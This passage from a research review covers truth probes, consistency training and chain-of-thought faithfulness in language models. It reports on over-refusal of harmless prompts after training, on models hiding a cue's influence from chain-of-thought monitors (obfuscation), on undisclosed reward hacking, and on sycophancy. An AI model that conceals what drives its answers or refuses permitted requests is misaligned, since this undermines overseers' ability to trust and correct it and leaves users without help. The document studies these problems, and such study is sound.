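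$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The first part measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model predicts each label from all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search usually begins with eight random labels. At each step it labels one more example, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. It occasionally accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

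With Llama 3 models, ICM did much better than CCS:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels for the last task came from single human annotators, and the test labels from a vote among four. Fine-tuning also changes the language model, while CCS only reads its activations, so this difference, rather than the form of consistency, may explain some of the gap between ICM and CCS.

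The penalty for contradictions was the less important part of ICM. Removing it made results on the misconceptions task only moderately worse. But on the helpfulness task, the search without it almost always gave every example the same label, which is another trivial solution. The penalty was useful mainly for preventing this.

Wen and colleagues also found that prompting a model with ICM's labels worked substantially better than prompting it with correct labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. They suggest that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. This is some evidence that mutual predictability finds a concept the model already has.

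The concept that ICM finds may not be the one the researchers want. In one test, they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, as they expected, because nothing in what the model has learned about good poems singles out the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why methods like ICM can improve accuracy. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, so the most coherent behaviour has the shortest description under the pretrained model. Preferring short descriptions reduces overfitting. But "agree with the professor" is also a short description, so this preference doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

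### Tests on harder data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on data with more realistic problems. They replaced ICM with a simpler procedure that repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that this procedure is about as accurate as ICM and uses much less compute.

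One task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Changing one solution's punctuation usually moved accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the model's activations than these changes are. Cluster normalization did not noticeably help CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

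Another test used statements from a political fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still tracked political leaning. The exceptions combined many PCA directions. This distraction was already present in the data, and a fact-checker would particularly want to avoid it.

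The mix of correct and wrong solutions in the training data also mattered. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA got much worse, as expected if normalization removes information about truth. Normalization should have done the same damage when all the solutions were wrong, but both methods worked about as well as on balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

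They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every method without labels for the task was about as confident on both. CCS does this partly because its confidence loss penalizes an output of 0.5 even when 0.5 is the best answer.

Labels from an unrelated task sometimes helped. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probe's area under the curve was 0.87. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the number-comparison probe reached only 0.67. Combining such labels with CCS, or combining many probes, improved some results, but no method was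 reliable on all the tests.

CCS is therefore used mainly as a baseline and a starting point for new methods. Its successors can be very accurate on standard tests, but without correct answers to check against, users cannot reliably tell whether a probe detects truth or a more prominent feature.

### Truth, belief and output

Nearly all of these results measure how often a probe's answers are correct. Accuracy is a reasonable measure for someone who wants to use a model to answer questions, but it is weak evidence about the model's beliefs and even weaker evidence about the causes of its output.

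*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which extends CCS, interprets the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. But an accurate probe could instead be reading the model's representation of an expert's view. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to remain even with more consistency constraints, because a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Laurito and colleagues found that telling Mistral-7B to answer like a careful professor raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76%, with or without cluster normalization. The model's weights were the same both times, so it isn't obvious which probe was closer to the model's own estimate. Training a probe on correct answers doesn't settle this either, because those answers record what people know.

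An accurate probe can be wrong as an explanation of the model's output. When wrong answers at the start of the prompt misled UnifiedQA, the CCS probe kept giving mostly correct answers. Burns and colleagues wanted this result, since they were looking for knowledge that the output failed to express. But when UnifiedQA got a question wrong only because of the prompt, the probe's correct answer doesn't explain the model's mistake.

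The reverse may have happened with Alice. If Chinchilla was going to copy her opinion, a probe that predicted that opinion misjudged the review but was closer to the cause of the output. Farquhar and colleagues count these probes as failures because their study was looking for knowledge. Judging the probes as explanations would require changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changed accordingly.

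Even a probe that reads truth perfectly may point in the wrong direction for such a test. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates true from false statements from the direction along which a researcher would have to move the activations to turn one into the other. Suppose a model stores truth y, which is 1 or −1, and pleasantness z in two numbers:

$$(y+z,\;z)$$

To read y, a probe has to subtract the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But to change y alone, a researcher has to change only the first number, by moving along (1, 0). Starting from a true statement with pleasantness z = 0, stored as (1, 0), moving against the probe's direction to (0, 1) makes the statement false but also raises its pleasantness to 1. If the output then changed, either feature could be responsible. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find the two directions separately, but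 their equations always give the same direction for both.

In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, few of the features most aligned with a truth probe were among those that mattered most to the model's answers. The CCS loss has no term for the model's output, so nothing in it favours the features that matter to those answers.

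## Language models trained to reason the same way with and without a cue

Unlike a truth probe, consistency training changes the language model, so it could make the model's own explanations more faithful. It usually trains the model to respond the same way to two prompts that ask the same question, one of which also contains a cue. The cue is often a user's opinion, which models tend to follow without mentioning it in their chain-of-thought.

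### One question, four methods

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives the example of a user who asks what 2 + 2 is. The options are 5 (answer A) and 4 (answer B), and the user says they like answer A. The model answers B when the user gives no opinion, but with the opinion it may answer A and write an argument for 5. Four training methods use the model's response to the prompt without the opinion to correct this.

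Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the text. The model first writes its reasoning and answer for the plain prompt. The trainer saves that text, y, and fine-tunes the model to write the same text when the prompt contains the cue:

$$L_{\text{BCT}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{cue}})$$

Here π_θ is the probability the model assigns to the text. The loss falls as the saved text becomes more likely, and computing it doesn't require knowing whether the text's answer is correct.

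Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's activations while it processes the prompt. Let h be the activations at token t and layer l, and h⁰ the activations of the model before training. The loss is the average squared distance

$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{t,l}(x_{\text{cue}})-h^{0}_{t,l}(x)\big\|^2$$

where x is the plain prompt. It covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the user's opinion comes first, these include the whole question.

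ACT trains the model to produce the plain prompt's activations when it is given the cued prompt. Irpan and colleagues got the idea from an experiment in which they overwrote the cued prompt's activations with those from the plain prompt, without any training. When they overwrote all layers, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

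Attention consistency training (AttCT), which Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced, matches attention patterns. A language model has many attention heads, and each head computes how much every token should draw on each earlier token. AttCT penalizes the difference between a head's pattern with the cue and its pattern without it, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

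$$L_{\text{AttCT}}=\mathbb{E}_{l,k,t}\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(A^{(l,k)}_{t}(x),\;A^{(l,k)}_{t}(x_{\text{cue}})\big)$$

A is the attention from token t in head k of layer l. Suppose a head's attention is 0.8 on the sum and 0.2 on option A for the plain prompt, and the reverse when the user prefers option A. The penalty is then 0.19. It would be 0 if the two patterns were the same.

Rate matching consistency training (RMCT) looks only at final answers. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to each prompt and count how often the model gives the cued answer. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, to bring the rate with the cue closer to the rate without it. The reward for response i is

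$$r_i=-(p_{\text{cue}}-p_{\text{plain}})\,(T_i-p_{\text{cue}})$$

where T_i is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. If the model answers A in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without it, each A gets a reward of −0.21 and each B gets 0.14. When the rates are equal, every reward is zero.

### From GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT as a way to make reasoning more faithful. They call an explanation faithful if people can use it to predict what the model will do on other inputs. For example, someone who reads a sound argument that 2 + 2 is 4 would expect the model to give the same answer whatever the user prefers. They conclude that "consistency, not correctness, is ultimately the key requirement for faithfulness".

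They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on prompts in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, which was sometimes right. They measured the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it than without the cue. On new sets of questions, the rate for suggested answers fell from 23% to 3%, a reduction of 86%. For eight types of cue absent from training, it fell from 43% to 27% on average, a reduction of 37%.

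Some of both improvements came from training the model on its own output, since fine-tuning on the same kind of text without any cues also lowered the two rates, to 16% and 38%. The consistency objective accounts for most of both improvements.

The gains on new cues were uneven. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time, down from 50% before training. When the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer, the rate fell only from 67% to 59%. Training on cues did not make the model more consistent when Chua and colleagues reworded a question, so the model had not learned consistency in general.

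The biased reasoning rate measures changes in answers, but for this model it was also a fair measure of unfaithfulness. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that agreed with a cue and found that, for most types of cue, the models never mentioned it. The original model mentioned a suggested answer in 4% of cases. Much of the biased reasoning was also hard to spot because it contained no contradictions. In a sample from MMLU, the share of responses that were biased but internally coherent fell from 27.2% to 15.1% after BCT.

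Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with ACT on newer models. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

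Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and ACT made little difference to it. Accuracy on questions without a cue changed by less than three percentage points in every case. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini with its separate thinking step turned off and scored only the answers, so these results don't show whether the models' explanations changed.

BCT worked much better than ACT against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer a harmful request. On one test, BCT cut their success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it to 52.2%. But a model can also learn to disregard too much of its prompt. After BCT, Gemini refused more harmless requests that looked harmful, and on one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

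Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the plain request, to avoid reinforcing bad behaviour. Training later did reinforce bad behaviour in Africa and Mani's sycophantic models.

BCT and ACT also seem to change the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its activations for the prompts with and without the cue moved further apart, even as its answers became more consistent. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT and AttCT shifted the same model's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. AttCT did especially well on sycophancy, cutting the biased reasoning rate on one test of suggested answers by 98% on average across five models.

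### Removing an influence or disclosing it

If a user's opinion changes the model's answer and the chain-of-thought doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause. Training can correct this by stopping the opinion from affecting the answer, so that silence about it becomes accurate. It can also leave the effect in place and teach the model to mention it. The share of responses with an undisclosed influence depends on both:

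$$\text{undisclosed}=\text{influence rate}\times(1-\text{mention rate})$$

The influence rate is the share of answers that the cue changes, and the mention rate is the share of those changed answers whose explanations disclose the cue's influence. If a cue changes 10% of answers and 8% of those come with a disclosure, 9.2% of all responses have an undisclosed influence. Either halving the influence rate or raising the mention rate to 54% would lower this to 4.6%.

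BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT all aim to lower the influence rate. If they bring it to zero, they make the chain-of-thought more faithful in one respect, although its other claims may still be wrong. This is the same kind of improvement as retraining an image classifier until it relies on the lungs, as its explanation map shows. The extent of the improvement depends on whether the cue stops influencing the model, including in prompts unlike those used in training.

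### How far the cue stops mattering

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all four methods on the same 1,213 questions. The cue was always a suggested answer placed before the question. The models answered with a single letter and no chain-of-thought, so the results show how the cue affected their answers, not what they would say about it.

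The table shows how much each method reduced the influence of wrong cues on Llama, measured as the drop in how often Llama switched to the cued answer on questions it had answered correctly without a cue.

| Method | Suggested answer, as in training | Average of five other cues |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20 points | 0 points |
| ACT | 32 points | 10 points |
| AttCT | 28 points | 7 points |
| RMCT | 51 points | 23 points |

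On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three-quarters of the trained cue's influence, and ACT and AttCT removed about half. Part of RMCT's success was misleading because, after training, the model answered D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours one letter will often seem to resist cues that name another.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the trained models would still follow a cue when it was correct. They took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and added a cue naming either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two rates fell by similar amounts. The drop for correct cues was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

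The losses should produce this result, because a model can minimize all four by ignoring the cue. The cue was also unreliable in the training data, where it was wrong for about 80% of the questions. Even when the cue was right, BCT often trained the models to give a different answer. Its target answer disagreed with the cue on 144 of these 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

Gupta and colleagues then changed BCT's targets to account for whether the cue was right. In one version, they used the correct answers to drop or replace bad targets. On Gemma, this preserved more of the influence of both correct and wrong cues. None of their variants taught either model to tell the two apart.

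An explanation can leave out a suggestion that had no effect on the answer and still be faithful, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. But ignoring correct suggestions makes a model less useful, because a user who knows the answer may no longer be able to correct the model by stating it. Developers who want a model to learn from its users will have to let some suggestions influence its answers, and the model would need to disclose that influence.

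### Cues in a different place

The position of the cue is a more direct problem for faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues moved it from before the question to just before the answer options, just after them, or the end of the prompt. Most methods worked well when the cue came just before the options and poorly when it came after them. With the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the wrong cues' influence on each model, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more than it had before training.

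RMCT on Llama was the main exception. When the cue moved from before the question to just after the options, the share of the cue's influence that RMCT removed fell by 23 percentage points. For the other three methods on Llama, that share fell by 83 to 87 points.

To check whether cues near the end are simply stronger, Gupta and colleagues compared cues that the original model followed about equally often whether they came before or after the options. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the cues' influence when they came before the options, but only 17% when they came after.

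For ACT and AttCT, this may be partly because each token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens. When the user's opinion comes before the question, it can affect the activations for the whole question, and both methods train the model to prevent that. When the opinion comes last, it can't affect those activations, so most of what the model learned doesn't apply.

Training with cues in all four positions helped BCT work on cues at the end of the prompt for both models, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start. A developer who tested only the trained position would miss the failures at other positions, and might wrongly conclude that a cue had no effect because the model didn't mention it.

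### The same attention heads

Gupta and colleagues also examined how the cue's remaining influence reached the answer. Earlier work had identified a small group of attention heads in these models that carry cues. The group includes reader heads, which attend from the answer position to the letter the cue names, and writer heads, which pass much of the cue's effect on to the answer.

To test whether training had removed this pathway, the researchers replaced the activations of these heads with their values from the plain prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that remained after training, depending on the model and method, much as it did in the original models. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

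So the pathway still worked after training, but it affected answers to trained cues less. Most of the errors in this test came from the five other kinds of cue, so the result is stronger evidence about those cues than about the trained one. The Llama figures also come from only one training run per method.

In a second experiment, the researchers copied attention weights from a trained model into the original one, a block of layers at a time, to find which layers were responsible for the improvement. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the cue-carrying heads reproduced between 49% and 73% of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to work mainly by changing the input to those heads.

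BCT followed the same pattern on Gemma, but on Llama the layers after the heads reproduced a quarter of its corrections. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier findings that BCT and ACT change a model differently. Those findings came from training losses and the overall direction in which activations moved, and neither measures what these heads do.

It is unclear whether the same limits apply to models that reason before answering. The two settings may be connected, because when Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5-Turbo using only responses without a chain-of-thought, biased reasoning on new cues still fell by 30% in responses with one. But a written argument gives a cue more ways to affect the answer, and Gupta and colleagues point out that BCT and RMCT were designed for responses with reasoning.

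### Teaching a model to mention the cue

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the opposite approach. They expected that later training might reward a model for using cues, whatever developers had done to prevent it, and they wanted the model to say so when it did. They called their method verbalization fine-tuning (VFT). It compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's responses with and without a cue, and uses the result to choose the training text:

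- If the cue changed the answer and the model didn't mention it, another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, edits the reasoning from the plain prompt so that it gives the cued answer and names the cue as the reason.
- If the cue changed the answer and the model said so, the response stays as it is. This almost never happened.
- If the answer stayed the same, the training text is the reasoning from the plain prompt, as in BCT.

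VFT therefore applies a consistency constraint only when the cue didn't affect the answer. If the cue changed the answer, the explanation should change too, so VFT trains the model to give different explanations with and without the cue.

The researchers compared three versions of the model: one with no preparation, one prepared with VFT, and one prepared with BCT, which they call a debiasing baseline. The VFT and BCT preparation used only two kinds of cue. They then trained all three versions with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following cues. On 90% of the prompts, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and only that answer earned a reward.

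The table gives results for the five kinds of cue that appeared in the reinforcement learning but not in the preparation. "Undisclosed" is the share of all responses in which the cue determined the answer and the model didn't say so.

| Preparation | Mention rate before | Undisclosed before | Mention rate after | Undisclosed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| BCT | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |
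| VFT | 43% | 6% | 94% | 6% |

Before reinforcement learning, BCT did best. It had lowered the influence rate from 10% to 2.5%, so there was little influence left to disclose, even though the model mentioned the cue less often when the cue did affect its answer.

Reinforcement learning reversed the ranking. All three models learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time, so the amount of undisclosed influence depended almost entirely on whether they mentioned the cues. BCT hadn't stopped the model from learning to use cues again, and the model didn't disclose that it was using them.

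Most of the undisclosed influence in the BCT version came from the reinforcement learning, since the model trained without BCT reached 88%. The test was also extreme, because few developers would knowingly reward a wrong answer on nine prompts out of ten. The result is strong evidence that the benefits of BCT can disappear when later training rewards the cue, but weaker evidence that BCT itself teaches models to hide a cue's influence.

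### Whether the admissions are informative

Before reinforcement learning, the VFT model avoided attributing its answer to a cue in 97% of the cases where the cue had not affected the answer. Its attributions were therefore informative, whereas a model could reach a high mention rate simply by attributing its answer to a cue in every response. However, the VFT model still missed more than half of the cases where a cue did affect its answer.

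By the end of reinforcement learning, the model mentioned the cue 94% of the time. This was accurate because the cue nearly always determined the answer by then, but for the same reason the mention rate can't show whether the model was reporting an influence or repeating a habit. At earlier checkpoints, when the cue did not yet determine every answer, Turpin and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the model's reports on influenced and uninfluenced responses. This average peaked at 77% and later fell to 57% (chance is 50%).

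The admissions also became less useful. After VFT alone, many named both the cued answer and the one the model's analysis favoured, so a reader could tell what the cue had changed. After reinforcement learning, most reported only a hint and the answer it gave. The model also sometimes used similar language when the prompt contained no cue. Some of these statements may have accurately reported other influences, such as the order of the options, but Turpin and colleagues could not tell.

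VFT carried over to cues that the reinforcement learning had left out. In a separate run with three such cues, the models still learned to follow them about 70% of the time. The undisclosed share was 15% with VFT, compared with 63% for the unprepared model and 66% with BCT. However, the cues were fairly similar to one another, and VFT may work less well for an influence that would be unusual for a model to describe.

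### Why BCT may teach silence

Imran and colleagues are concerned that consistency training can cause obfuscation, meaning that the model stops mentioning a cue but continues to follow it. Someone monitoring the model by reading its chain-of-thought could then miss the cue's influence. BCT carries this risk because the model wrote the target text for a prompt with no cue. The text therefore never mentions one, and the loss penalizes any response that does.

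Suppose a model opens its reasoning with a remark about the user's opinion 30% of the time. The saved text opens differently, so the model can give that opening a probability of at most 0.7, which adds at least 0.36 to the loss. If the model then gives the saved answer a probability of 0.9, the answer adds only 0.11. In this example, the model can lower its loss more by dropping the remark than by changing its answer, even if the remark said that the user was wrong.

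RMCT avoids this direct penalty. In the earlier example, every response that answers A gets −0.21, and every response that answers B gets 0.14, even if it mentions the user's opinion and explains why that opinion is mistaken.

Training can still indirectly penalize mentioning the cue if responses that mention it are also more likely to follow it. Suppose 40 of 100 responses give the cued answer, A, and 60 give B. If 30 of the A responses and 6 of the B responses mention the opinion, the average reward is −0.15 for responses that mention it and 0.09 for the rest. Training would then discourage mentions as well as the cued answer. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend applying RMCT only to outcomes such as the final answer, not to the reasoning itself.

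### The evidence for obfuscation

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B to write a chain-of-thought and ignore an argument for a wrong answer. They tested the models on very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with that cue and five others. When a model switched to the cued answer after the cue appeared, they recorded whether its response mentioned the cue.

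| | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Fell on both models, more than with RMCT | Fell on both models |
| Following other cues, on average | Fell on Llama, no clear change on GPT OSS | Fell on both models |
| Mentioning the trained cue | Fell substantially on both models | Fell on GPT OSS |
| Mentioning other cues, on average | Fell substantially on both models | Rose on GPT OSS, no significant fall on Llama |

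They also trained versions of both models on pairs of identical prompts without a cue. When trained with BCT, these versions mentioned cues about as often as the original models did. The fall in mentions therefore came from the consistency objective rather than from fine-tuning in general.

The measure could exaggerate the fall because the researchers sampled only one response with the cue and one without it. A model that was guessing could switch to the cued answer by chance. The questions were hard enough for this to matter, since neither model got more than 18% of them right without a cue. A model that guessed at random among five options would switch to the cued one on 16% of questions even if the cue had no effect, and an explanation that didn't mention the cue would then be accurate.

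Suppose 40 responses switch before training, 24 because of the cue and 16 by chance, and the model mentions the cue in half of the 24. The mention rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If training leaves only 4 switches caused by the cue and the same 16 by chance, the rate falls to 2 out of 20, or 10%, even though the model still mentions the cue in half of the responses that switch because of it.

This cannot easily explain the difference between BCT and RMCT. On Llama, both methods reduced the influence of the untrained cues by about the same amount, but only BCT clearly reduced mentions of them. On GPT OSS, BCT did not clearly change the average influence of those cues but still reduced mentions of them. The GPT OSS result is the best evidence that BCT causes obfuscation, although the average combines an increase for one cue with decreases for others.

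The count of mentions is also broad, since it includes any text that would make no sense without the cue, even a vague reference. Zaman and Srivastava's cue-mention test is stricter and requires the model to state that the cue influenced its answer. Some of the mentions that BCT removed might therefore have revealed little about why the model chose its answer.

The two experiments with BCT on Llama are reasonably consistent. Turpin and colleagues found that BCT cut the mention rate from 8% to 4% on cues not used in training, but lowered the influence rate by even more. BCT can therefore reduce total undisclosed influence while making the remaining influences harder to detect. This problem was hard to see in GPT-3.5-Turbo because the model hardly mentioned cues even before BCT.

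RMCT looks better for monitoring, but it requires a lot of sampling. Imran and colleagues needed only 64 questions but sampled 256 responses to each, or 16,384 in all, while BCT used about 4,100 training examples. GPT OSS was an exception to RMCT's advantage, as it mentioned the trained cue significantly less often after RMCT training. The indirect penalty could be the cause, though the study did not test this.

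Imran and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, adding a separate reward for mentioning a cue, which would combine the aims of RMCT and VFT. The reward would need to depend on whether the cue had changed the answer, because a model rewarded for every mention would learn to attribute its answers to cues it had ignored.

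## Checks that reasoning agrees with the answer and with other samples

Training a model to ignore a cue requires two versions of each prompt, but some checks need only the model's responses to one prompt. Researchers can check whether the final answer follows from the reasoning written before it, or sample several chains of thought and check whether they lead to the same answer. Developers also use both kinds of agreement as training rewards.

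### How a shared bias wins the vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting over chains of thought. A program samples N chains for a question, ignores their reasoning and returns the most common answer:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]$$

where yᵢ is the answer of chain i. Voting often helps a lot. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote among 40 chains raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

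Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", and 60% of a model's reasoning chains reach it. Suppose also that adding a professor's remark in favour of "yes" lowers that share to 40%. The table shows how often a vote among the chains is right.

| Chains sampled | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

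The remark lowers the accuracy of one chain by 20 percentage points and that of a 25-chain vote by about 70. Voting cancels errors that differ between chains, but it amplifies the effect of the remark because every chain comes from the same prompt. If none of the chains mentions the remark, reading all 25 won't reveal its effect.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as a way to estimate the model's probabilities for different answers. More samples make the estimate more precise, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. The claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* that accuracy always rises with more chains is therefore wrong for questions where the most probable answer is wrong.

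When there are many possible answers, a correct minority can still win if the errors are scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem are the same:

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of those that give answer a. Suppose two of eight chains are right. If the six wrong answers all differ, C is 0 and the correct answer wins with two votes. If four of the six are the same and the other two differ from each other, C is 0.4 and the most common wrong answer wins by four votes to two.

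Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. With reasoning on, chains that made mistakes were more likely to agree on the same one. The index rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of maths problems. The increase remained when only problems on which both modes made several errors were counted, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. Voting did not become less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the chains were right, from 37% to 14%.

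Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is correct. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) found that models tend to reproduce correct reasoning more reliably than wrong reasoning when they regenerate part of it. However, *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models repeat the same wrong answer in every sample no less often than smaller models, and possibly more often.

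### Voting as a training reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. A response gets the reward if its answer matches the majority answer, so training doesn't require labeled answers. This can work while the majority is more accurate than a single response, but the model can get the full reward by giving the same answer every time.

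*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this from a small Qwen model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. Every sampled response to these questions ended in 0, so they all received full reward even though the answers contradicted the reasoning.

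A milder form of the problem appears in *From the Inside Out* (2026), where a larger Qwen model trained on majority votes became more consistent much faster than one trained on correct answers, but this consistency did not make it more accurate. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse.

### Whether voting makes reasoning more faithful

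*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, January 2026) tested whether voting improves faithfulness as well as accuracy. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 chains per problem. To score faithfulness, Mehta also asked each model to answer without reasoning. A chain scored 1 if its answer differed from this direct answer and 0 if it matched. The idea was that a chain that changes the answer must have contributed to it.

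| Model | Accuracy, 1 chain | 5 chains | 20 chains | Faithfulness score, 1 chain | 5 chains | 20 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The only significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's gain with five chains. Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks" and that producing several lines of reasoning leads it to abandon answers that were right at first. This would explain both its lower accuracy and its much higher faithfulness score.

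The study's design makes this explanation unlikely. Each chain was scored separately before the vote, so voting could not change a chain's score. The study reports 26 model calls per problem, the sum of 1, 5 and 20, which suggests that the model wrote each chain in a separate call and could not see the others. If so, the average score should be about the same however many chains Mehta sampled. The jump from 0.27 to 0.89 more likely comes from a fault in collecting or reading the answers. Claude's accuracy of 74.3% also suggests such a fault, since no whole number of correct answers out of 100 gives that figure.

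The reported 95% intervals are also too narrow. The interval for Claude's score with one chain is 0.23 to 0.31, but 100 scores of 0 or 1 would give an interval of about 0.18 to 0.36. With intervals that wide, most of the changes for the other three models could be due to chance.

The score mostly measures whether a model needs written working to solve the problem. DeepSeek's chains were nearly always right, so when its direct answer differed, the direct answer was usually wrong. A chain also scores 1 if a mistake in it turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one. The study is therefore good evidence that voting improves accuracy more for some models than for others, but it doesn't show that voting makes reasoning more or less faithful.

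### Whether the answer follows from the reasoning

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that wrote that something in a recording "rings three times" and then answered 2. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to prevent such contradictions, and it rewards a self-contradictory response whenever the final answer is right.

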